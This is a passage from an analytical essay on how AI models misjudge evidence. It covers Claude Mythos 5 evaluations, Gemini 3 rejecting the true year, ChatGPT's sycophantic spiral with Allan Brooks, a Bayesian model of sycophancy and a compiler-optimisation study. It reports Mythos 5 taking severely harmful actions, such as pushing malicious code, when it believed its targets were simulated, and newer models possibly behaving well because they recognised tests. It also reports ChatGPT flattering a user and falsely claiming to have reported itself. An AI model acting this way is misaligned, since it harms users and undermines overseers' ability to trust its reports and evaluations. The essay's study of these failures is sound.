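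The best evidence about a remedy comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic took a version of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further on a wider range of tasks designed to teach it about boundaries. In one type of task, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The researchers then tested this version in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model graded it from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with about 5.2 for the midway version and about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

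Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5 because it suspected they made the model lazy and because its employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scale.

Most of the older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, with averages of up to 5.9. Yet in a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while no other model did so in more than 39%. So a tendency to biased reasoning does not by itself predict an attack. Ability may partly explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 held back from an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, and a more capable model would meet fewer of those.

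Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of those runs, and only when they had said the environment was fake. They were right, so it is hard to know how much these results should count against them. Both models looked better in AISI's larger evaluation, which used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for the still newer Claude Opus 5.5.

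The two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Suspecting an alignment test gives a model a reason to behave well, unlike Mythos 5's suspicion that its targets were imaginary, which gave it an excuse to attack them.

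Anthropic's training experiment shows that training can lower the score for biased reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Both versions' scores come from simulated scenarios, and training a model to respect boundaries might also make it better at recognising when it is being tested on them. It would help to compare the two versions on tasks that neither could distinguish from ordinary work, if anyone can build such tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. AISI's researchers are giving METR the transcripts of their own incidents.

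## Rejecting a true date and accepting a false discovery

The Claude models misread the systems around them, but models can also misjudge what people tell them, by believing too little or too much. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept the current year when a user correctly stated it. Earlier that year, OpenAI's ChatGPT spent almost three weeks falsely assuring a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

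### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it rejected the date. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Google had trained it on data only through 2024, and at first it had no connection to the internet. Gemini dismissed Karpathy's proofs as fabrications and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date after a Google search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. The model then apologised and announced "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

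Its reasoning seems to have gone roughly like this:

1. Nothing in the training data comes from 2025.
2. So it is still 2024.
3. The user says that it is November 2025 and produces documents with that date.
4. Nobody can have a genuine document from the future, so these are fakes.
5. The user is therefore trying to deceive.

The mistake is in the move from step 1 to step 2. After developers stop collecting training data, they spend months training and testing the model, and people then use it for a year or more. Nearly all of a released model's conversations therefore take place after its training data end. A model used in November 2025 will normally have no data from that month, so the lack of such data is no evidence that the month hasn't arrived. The steps after step 2 are reasonable enough. If it really had been 2024, a news article from November 2025 would have been fake, and it would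 have made sense to distrust the person who supplied it.

Gemini also made a second mistake. Once it suspected a trick, it took further proof as more of the trick, much as Mythos 5 had taken signs of the real internet as signs of a more elaborate simulation. But Gemini did accept the search result, though it could have decided that this was part of the trick too. It was right to accept it, because a doubted source should be checked against evidence that the source doesn't control. Karpathy chose what to put into the conversation, but he didn't write Google's results.

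*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a less visible version of the same error. The post's author asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In its chain of thought, which Google shows users in lightly summarised form, the model decided that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then improved the flow and clarity, so a writer who read only the edited text might never have learned that the model had mistaken the news for fiction.

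### Hume on surprising reports

It can be rational to distrust a surprising report. David Hume gave the classic account in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that testimony is evidence because experience shows that witnesses usually tell the truth. When a witness reports something that goes against all other experience, we have to weigh the chance that it happened against the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken. For Hume, testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

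Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable if its starting probability was very low. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that everything Karpathy said and showed was 50 times more probable if the year was 2025 than if it was 2024. A model that initially gave 2025 a 1 in 1,000 chance should raise that to about 5 per cent and continue to doubt him. Given the same testimony, a model that started at 95 per cent should end up at about 99.9 per cent.

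Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, since facts so unlike anything he knew required very strong testimony. But he added that frost was not *contrary* to the prince's experience, because the prince had never seen a northern winter. Gemini's training data likewise ended before 2025, so they did not contradict the date. Its error is less excusable than the prince's, though, because people have written a great deal about language models and when their training data end, and such models learn from text of that kind.

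### True news that models denied in 2026

In early January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later Brian Barrett, an editor at *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right, while ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity got it wrong. ChatGPT wrote, "That didn't happen." A longer extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* shows that it also said the user had probably confused the claim with real events that people online describe in dramatic or misleading ways, and that Maduro was still in power.

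ChatGPT's error was more excusable than Gemini's. The year 2025 was bound to arrive, whereas foreign troops seldom capture a president. Hume would have approved of some doubt about the raid, but not of a flat denial from a source with no information either way. The version that *Wired* used had training data up to September 2024, which included nothing about the 15 months or so before the raid. For that period, it was like the woman in Pollock's windowless room before anyone tells her about the rain. It should have withheld judgment or looked for the news.

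ChatGPT could have searched the web to check. *Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models whose data stop at a certain date. Columbia Journalism Review disagrees, arguing that a cutoff date would make the answers consistently out of date, and Columbia University's Tow Center found that they were not. Part of the problem may therefore be how a model decides whether to search. Unjustified confidence that a report is false can stop a model from looking for the evidence that would correct it.

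The problem lasted beyond the first few hours. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long quarrel with ChatGPT about Maduro and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. The blogger then asked Claude, which said that a well-calibrated AI would admit to being unsure and update readily on credible corrections. That is good advice, but an annoyed user had asked for an opinion on a rival product, and we would expect a chatbot to take the user's side.

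When a document contradicts a model's memory, the model more often accepts the document too readily than rejects it wrongly. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured this in *ClashEval* (2024). They asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered some of the answers. The models abandoned correct answers for false ones in the documents more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was wildly off, and more often when they had been less confident to begin with. These models are old now, but the pattern is sensible. It also helps explain why Gemini rejected the true date. Holding on to whatever one is most confident about works only if that confidence is justified, and Gemini had no good reason to be so confident about the date.

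### Allan Brooks and his new mathematics

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* brought the Brooks case to wide attention in August 2025. Milton (2026) tells it in more detail in *Man vs. Machine*, with long extracts from the transcripts. On 6 May 2025 Brooks, who had not finished high school, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and that night asked ChatGPT a few questions about it. He wondered whether mathematics was too flat for a world that moves through time. Within 36 messages, the chatbot told him he was putting into words what advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper".

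Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory, "chronoarithmics", in which numbers acquire new properties as time passes. ChatGPT soon declared that they had used it to break modern cryptography, and on 15 May Brooks warned the American National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the whole exchange took 300 hours.

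Brooks had a hunch about numbers, and ChatGPT called it brilliant on the basis of the hunch alone. He had relied on the chatbot for years, for recipes and for work, so he had some reason to treat its praise as an informed opinion, and he wrote back with more confidence. ChatGPT then based its next reply on his message and its own earlier praise, a conversation in which both parties treated the theory as established. Each now had apparent support for the theory, although the exchange contained very little evidence and had taught neither of them anything new about numbers. Together they had built the kind of system at issue in the isolation objection.

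Support from others added little evidence for the theory. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic, but they were relying on the chatbot's praise. An earlier version of Gemini told him that he was a modern Einstein *if* the theory was viable, which left open whether it was. ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with Gemini's assessment.

Brooks kept raising doubts, and Futurism reports that he asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he pointed out his lack of schooling, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. On 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, with a theory that existed only inside their conversation. This was roughly the isolation objection, and ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother suspected mania,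 ChatGPT said that not everyone was ready to see what lay "under the veil".

Each of these doubts could have led Brooks to a defeater. But he took them to the source whose reliability was in question, and a source's assurance that it is reliable is very weak evidence, since an unreliable source would give the same assurance.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* explains that he used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Milton gives the results for one conversation of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and told him he was special in 91 per cent.

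ChatGPT agreed 86 per cent of the time although the theory was worthless, so its agreement was weak evidence that the theory was sound. Even if it always agreed with sound theories, its agreement would be only about 1.16 times (1 divided by 0.86) as likely for a sound theory as for a worthless one. This is a rough illustration, not a measurement, because agreeing with a message is not quite the same as endorsing the theory. Asking 50 times would not have helped much, because the same bias affected every answer.

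This was not an isolated case. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found markers of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' nearly as well as the researchers' labels matched one another. Because all 19 people had reported harm, the study can't show how much more sycophantic these conversations were than ordinary ones.

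### How the spell broke

By late May, Brooks was telling astronomers that he had decoded a message from aliens. He was first shaken when none of them replied, not even the junior ones. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so this time he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be incorrect. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%", which is a rebutting defeater. It added that the other AI had more likely failed to understand the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement, which is an undercutting defeater for everything ChatGPT had told him. Brooks passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, then admitted that none of it was real.

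Gemini's answer was right, but one exchange can't show that it was the better judge, or that it would have stood by that answer against a user who wanted the opposite. About a week earlier, it had been talking about Einstein. The main thing that had changed was the question. Asking for the odds that a discovery is incorrect encourages a little doubt, just as his earlier questions had encouraged belief.

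Brooks had come close to a better test. Only one of the security experts he contacted replied, sending him some puzzles to crack with the new theory before going silent too. A puzzle whose solution someone else holds provides the same kind of check as the payment records in the shop, because the method either produces that solution or doesn't, however enthusiastic its users are.

ChatGPT's confession is also less impressive than it looks. It might have been a response to Gemini's arguments, but Brooks had turned on the chatbot by then, so agreeing with him meant agreeing that it had deceived him. When he wrote "You are dangerous," it told him he was right. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have done so and promised that people would review the case. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, believed that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but he found its claims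 so convincing that he asked the company. OpenAI confirmed that it couldn't, so at least this part of the confession was as unfounded as the earlier praise.

### A Bayesian model of the spiral

One could put the whole affair down to a trusting user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue against this with a mathematical model in which the user makes no mistakes in updating her beliefs. She is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the truth is that they are safe, and she starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

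1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π (the Greek letter pi, here just a label for the degree of sycophancy) it picks whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and it invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
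4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' theorem.

The bot's only objective is to please her in the current round, not to convince her of anything in particular. The paper calls a conversation a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for the sycophancy of leading models in 2025.

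The first user is naive and assumes the bot is impartial. For her, each report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim it supports by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). To get from even odds to 99 to 1, she needs twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, while 1.5 to the power of 11 is only about 86. With an impartial bot, chance alone produces such an excess in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. A wholly sycophantic bot tells her whatever she leans towards, which makes her more likely to say it again, and half of all conversations end in a catastrophic spiral. Even when π is 0.1, the rate is significantly higher than with the impartial bot. A bot that makes things up at random also deludes some users, but fewer at every level, so sycophancy does harm beyond that of fabrication alone.

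### What the remedies achieve

Requiring the bot to report only true evidence helps, but not enough, because it can still choose which piece to report. In the paper's settings, the bot has two pieces of evidence, and a piece picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way. If the user voices the false opinion, a wholly sycophantic bot can support it truthfully whenever at least one piece points the wrong way, which happens 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, of the time. If she voices the true opinion, the bot gives her misleading evidence only when both pieces mislead, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

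Let *p* be her confidence in the falsehood. The chance that the next report favours the falsehood is then 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half once *p* passes about 0.71. The truthful flatterer tends to lead her back to the truth when her confidence is below that threshold, and further away when it is above. Three misleading reports at the start are enough to raise her confidence to 77 per cent, which is above the threshold.

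Another remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic, starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about the bot and the vaccines at the same time. The table shows how often each pairing ended in a catastrophic spiral, compared with the rate for an impartial bot.

| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Naive | Above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1, rising to half of conversations at π = 1 |
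| Reports only truths | Naive | Less common, but still above that rate from π = 0.1 and rising with π |
| May invent evidence | Informed | Much less common; above that rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Reports only truths | Informed | Less common than with a naive user, but above that rate from π = 0.2 |

The decline in the third row occurs because blatant flattery is easy to detect. The informed user notices that the bot always agrees with her, stops listening, and stays near 50 per cent, neither deluded nor better informed. Surprisingly, the last row shows that the truthful bot is more dangerous to a warned user than the bot that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot tells selective truths.

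The paper's title slightly overstates what the simulations show. The naive user calculates perfectly, but she wrongly assigns a probability of zero to her source being sycophantic. Updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero, so no undercutting defeater can make her doubt the source. Half of such users end up deluded, but this result reflects that assumption more than the limits of rationality.

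The informed user is the fairer test, and her risk is limited. If one's picture of where the evidence comes from is correct, the probability that it will ever favour a false hypothesis by 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. For her, this limit holds on average over the values of π she thinks possible, though the probability can be higher for a particular value. Her risk is therefore small but real. The paper accepts that the remedies can bring the increase down to a low level, but argues that even a small increase is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots, which seems right. Real users also have a much vaguer picture of their chatbot than she does. Brooks carried on for days after telling ChatGPT that it had become his "hype man".

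The model leaves out the remedy that worked for Brooks, which was consulting a second source. The simulated user has nobody else to ask and nothing else to look at for 100 rounds. Future work could test how much an occasional report from a second source would help, and how much less it would help if that source were sycophantic too.

### Judging the source, and how newer models do

Gemini rejected true testimony, and ChatGPT accepted nearly everything. Defeater-sensitivity has to include judging where a challenge comes from, and in particular how likely the source would be to provide the same evidence if the claim were false. A model that simply gave way to half of all challenges would not solve the problem. Brooks would have been just as excited about a bad theory as about a good one, so his excitement should have counted for almost nothing. A Google search would have been very unlikely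 to return many pages from 2025 if the year had been 2024. A model's memory is also a source and has to be judged in the same way. It is often reliable on events before the training data end, but it can't show whether something happened last week.

The evidence so far suggests that newer models flatter users less, though not all of them do. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, to be less sycophantic than the model Brooks had used. Milton reports that, according to OpenAI, later changes cut improper responses to users in mental distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by simulating a user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, a newer ChatGPT model and Claude pushed back, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and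 Gemini encouraged the delusions. McGill University describes another test that ran eight models through 16 such scenarios of 12 turns each. Gemini, which had talked Brooks out of his theory, replied with wishes of "profound clarity" when the user announced a plan to take a message to the world from the tallest building in London.

In tests with false news, AI systems sometimes debunked the claims and sometimes repeated them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models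 repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims. Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published its corrections, so a lack of available evidence can't explain them all.

These tests also share a weakness in that they include only false claims and deluded simulated users. A chatbot that denied everything would have gotten full marks on NPR's test, but it would also have denied the capture of Maduro. A chatbot that responded to every grand idea with concern for the user's health would do well with these simulated users but badly with an amateur who had found a real proof. A fairer test would pair true claims with false ones, such as a real report of a president's capture with an invented one, or a sound proof with a flawed one. The same sort of person would present both claims with the same enthusiasm. The score would be the difference between the model's two responses,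 so a model that always agreed or always denied would earn no points.

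## The compiler experiment: successful actions, wrong explanations

A model can do something that works and still be wrong about why it worked. The good result makes the explanation seem more credible than it is. Chacón Sartori's March 2026 study tried to measure how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.5 had to make computer programs run faster and, in a separate task, improve the training of a small neural network. It had to explain every change it made.

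Both tasks ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model read measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, picked a change from a fixed menu, and then saw the new measurements.

The first task concerned compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a processor. Programmers can add notes to the code that tell the compiler how to treat a loop, a block of code that runs many times. The model could choose from 12 changes of this kind. One type, vectorisation, applies a single instruction to several numbers at once. Another, prefetching, fetches data from memory before the loop needs it. The model worked on ten small numerical programs and could read three measurements: how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle, how often it wrongly predicted which way the program would go next, and its cache miss rate. A cache is a small, fast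 memory close to the processor, and a miss means the data had to come from somewhere slower.

In the second task, the model adjusted the training of a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Training repeatedly nudges the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The model could choose from 24 changes, such as making the nudges larger or smaller. It could read the loss directly, along with the gradients, which indicate how far and in which direction to nudge each number.

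Chacón Sartori measured two success rates. The action success rate is the share of rounds in which the change improved the result. The "abductive success rate" is the share in which the stated cause matched the measurements. For example, an explanation that smaller nudges would steady the training counted as a match if the training became steadier. This is a weaker test than grounding, because a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence.

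| Task | Action helped | Explanation matched | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% | 13% to 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | 50% to 60% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming that both scores cover the same rounds. In at least 31% of rounds in the compiler task, the model took a helpful action but gave an explanation that didn't match. In at least 30% of rounds in the training task, it gave a matching explanation but took an action that didn't help, though it got both right at least half the time.

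### Two examples and some doubts about the scores

One of the compiler programs, jacobi-2d, repeatedly replaces each number in a grid with the average of itself and its neighbours. The model proposed vectorising the loop to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.17% to 22.18% in every round. Chacón Sartori thinks the real cause was probably more efficient prefetching by the processor, or more instructions running in parallel. He acknowledges that the experiment didn't measure the factors responsible, so this explanation is also a guess.

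The best result may have been due to noise, with nothing to explain. If ten results differ only by noise, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than their mean, so noise of around 0.8% in each timing would be enough to produce a best result like this one. Chacón Sartori ran each configuration 20 times, which makes that much noise less likely but doesn't remove disturbances that affect all 20 runs.

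In the training example, the model noticed that the gradients had spiked after a switch to a different training method, SGD, and correctly blamed the switch. It then capped the gradients. The loss on images held back from training rose 52%, from 0.77 to 1.17. Changing the training method again was also an option.

The second score seems to work differently in these two examples. The jacobi-2d explanation failed because the miss rate didn't fall after the change, while the training explanation passed because the gradients had spiked before the change, even though the remedy then didn't work. Recognising what has gone wrong is easier than predicting what a change will do, so some of the difference between 41% and 90% may come from the scoring.

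The action scores need a baseline too. If any speed-up counted as a success, a change that did nothing would appear to help about half the time, and 72% would be much less impressive. The 60% and 90% figures could also come from a single run of ten rounds, with six helpful actions and nine matching explanations. If so, the true rate of helpful actions could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In a side experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, average action success on the compiler task was only 33% with five rounds and 20% with ten. Chacón Sartori doesn't explain why these figures are so far below 72%.

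*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes a similar system, ComPilot, in which ordinary language models optimise loops with feedback from a compiler. Researchers should be able to run more trials by scoring the explanations in a system like that too.

### How much of the cause can be observed

Chacón Sartori's account of the results rests on what he calls the observability gap, the difference between the information needed to identify a cause and the information available. He defines it as

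Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

C stands for the true causes and O for what can be observed. H(C), the entropy of C, measures how uncertain the causes are before any observation. I(O; C), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the observations remove on average.

Suppose a loop is slow for one of four equally likely reasons, two of which involve memory. The entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to single out one reason in four. A measurement that shows only whether the reason involves memory gives one of those answers, so the gap is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The gap would be 0 if the measurement identified the exact reason, and 1 if it read the same in all four cases.

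In the compiler task, Chacón Sartori argues, the gap is large, so the model relies on what it learned in training. Programmers have written advice about loops for decades, and much of it works, so the model's actions often succeed. Its explanations fail because the measurements reveal little about what happens inside the processor. In the training task the gap is small, and the model can more or less identify the cause from its measurements. But knowing that the gradients have spiked isn't enough to determine which of 24 changes will help.

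This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Chacón Sartori classed the two tasks as low and high in observability without calculating the gap for either. That would require a list of the true causes and their probabilities, which the compiler task lacks. He acknowledges that the tasks also differ in the size of the menu, the quality of the available advice and the complexity of the system. He suggests degrading the measurements in the training task and changing nothing else. If he is right, the explanations should then deteriorate more than the actions.

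The account also doesn't fully explain jacobi-2d. A large gap explains why the model couldn't find the true cause, but not why it would stand by a false one. The miss rate was one of the three measurements the model received, and it hadn't changed, so it couldn't explain the change in speed. This was a rebutting defeater that the model could have noticed without seeing inside the processor. It would have been better for the model to say that it didn't know why the change helped.

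Chacón Sartori also claims that when little can be observed, greater coherence goes with less grounding. His data can't support this, because he didn't measure coherence. He treated it as constant because the model had to fill in a fixed format linking observation, hypothesis and action. But a model can fill in that format with claims that don't fit together, and even if coherence were constant, the experiment couldn't show that it rises as grounding falls. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that an orderly explanation can accompany a successful action and still name the wrong cause.

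When the models used their extended reasoning modes, the rate of mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, although the programs sped up less. Chacón Sartori suggests that the models were more cautious about acting on uncertain hypotheses.

### Lovely and likely explanations

The compiler task is a useful test of inference to the best explanation because "best" can mean either likeliest or loveliest. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) defines the loveliest explanation as the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. He contrasts this with the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is very likely correct but provides hardly any understanding.

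Lipton objects that the advice to infer the most likely explanation is almost empty, because what we wanted to know was how to tell which explanation is most likely. He compares it to being told that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. He proposes that scientists use an explanation's "loveliness" as a guide to how likely it is. They favour explanations that cover many phenomena, make precise claims, describe a mechanism, connect things that seemed unrelated, or simplify the overall picture.

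The cache explanation is lovely by these standards because it describes a mechanism, is simple, and would apply to many programs. But "vectorising made the program faster by reducing cache misses" can't be more probable than "vectorising made the program faster", because it is the same claim with a mechanism added. Bas van Fraassen used this point to argue against inference to the best explanation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the point is obvious only when one hypothesis extends another, as it does here.

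By contrast, some explanations in the training task resemble the opium explanation. "Training is unstable because the gradients vary so much" is probably true, but it does little more than restate the measurements. This may be why such explanations often matched but were of little help in choosing a remedy.

Lipton writes that an explanation's likeliness depends on all the available evidence, while its loveliness does not, or not in the same way (quoted from his book on the subject in Apologetics315's *Book Review*, 2010). After ten flat readings, the cache explanation was much less likely than it had been before the first, but just as lovely.

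Chacón Sartori's view that training favours lovely explanations needs some qualification, because models can fall short on simplicity, which is one part of loveliness. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models artificial puzzles with many valid hypotheses and scored whether the answers were both correct and as simple as possible. The models coped with simple puzzles but struggled to find the simplest correct hypotheses in complex ones. Attention to explanation is also not always a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in some experiments greatly overrated simple explanations, but in others those who gave explanatory considerations more weight were more accurate.

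Lipton also describes testing explanations against evidence by asking why one thing happened *rather than* another. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one maternity ward of his hospital caught childbed fever far more often than women in the other. Overcrowding and poor diet couldn't explain the difference if they were the same in both wards. But medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the infection rate fell.

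For jacobi-2d, the same question is why the program ran faster with vectorisation than without it. The miss rate was practically the same either way, so it can be ruled out as the cause, as Semmelweis ruled out diet. Chacón Sartori's guess about prefetching could be tested in a similar way by switching off automatic prefetching on a processor that allows it. If prefetching was the cause, the speed-up should disappear.

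### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that even a reasoner who compares explanations perfectly can compare only the ones that someone has thought of. If all of those are false, the best of them is only the best of a bad lot. Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but they should not believe it, because they haven't thought of a mouse.

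A language model gets most of its hypotheses from what people have written. Advice about slow loops often mentions cache misses, but people write much less about how one processor's prefetching behaves on one grid, and few write up a 1% speed-up that turned out to be noise. Van Fraassen's argument therefore implies that a model will do worst when people seldom write about the true cause.

The first of Lipton's two replies is that we can always add "none of the above" to the list, so that it must include a true answer. Dellsén responds with the example of a ransacked house. "Nobody broke in" doesn't explain the broken lock or the missing valuables, so burglary will always be the better explanation, whatever actually happened. For the same reason, a model asked for the best explanation would seldom answer that the cause is something it hasn't thought of, even when that is the most likely answer.

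Lipton's second reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists are good at ranking theories. Lipton argues that ranking well requires mostly true background beliefs. Scientists arrived at those beliefs by proposing and ranking earlier theories, so they must have been good at proposing true ones. Dellsén objects that "ranking well" is ambiguous. Scientists can rank theories correctly by the evidence they have even if their background beliefs are false, but nobody can rank theories directly by how close they are to the truth.

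On Lipton's view, a model that has learned from competent engineers should inherit good hypotheses as well as good judgment. The compiler results suggest a limit to this. People keep repeating advice about loops because following it makes programs run faster, even if the reason given for it is wrong. A model trained on such text would learn good actions but less reliable explanations, which fits the pattern Chacón Sartori found, if the pattern is real.

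Jonah Schupbach replies that the objection faults the inference for the explanations it starts from, when no form of reasoning can guarantee good starting points. Dellsén answers that a valid deduction at least can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. In the cheese example both premises are true, since the noises are real and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered, but the conclusion is still improbable. Schupbach's reply does suggest an experiment. If a model's only problem is a bad lot, it should do well when given a list that includes the true cause.

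Many other philosophers, including Lipton, revise the rule to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Nobody has said precisely how good that is, and Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, objects that such conditions restrict the inference far too much. But the jacobi-2d case doesn't require a precise threshold, because an explanation that predicts fewer cache misses isn't good enough if the misses don't fall. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, also argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the inference.

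Igor Douven, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, says the problem is that the premise is comparative (one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals) while the conclusion is absolute (that hypothesis is true). One solution, which he credits to Theo Kuipers, is to conclude only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals. A model following this rule could report that cache misses were the best explanation it had considered, without claiming that they were the cause. Dellsén prefers to treat the best hypothesis as a working hypothesis for further investigation, much as Peirce did. This suits the compiler task, since the model had ten rounds to investigate and the first reading that showed no change would have counted against the hypothesis.

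### Coming up with explanations and choosing between them

The compiler experiment recorded only the hypothesis the model settled on, so it can't show whether the model failed to think of a good hypothesis or thought of one and chose another. Other experiments have separated generating hypotheses from choosing among them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls the first stage weak abduction, which produces a hypothesis without much commitment to it, and the second strong abduction, which picks the best one. It attributes at least weak abduction to language models.

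The test results suggest that producing the right hypothesis is harder than choosing it from a list. In *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), models diagnosed patients from their symptoms. When the models ranked diagnoses from a list, the strongest model put the right one in its top three 98.7% of the time. When they had to generate the diagnoses themselves, the best figure was 63%.

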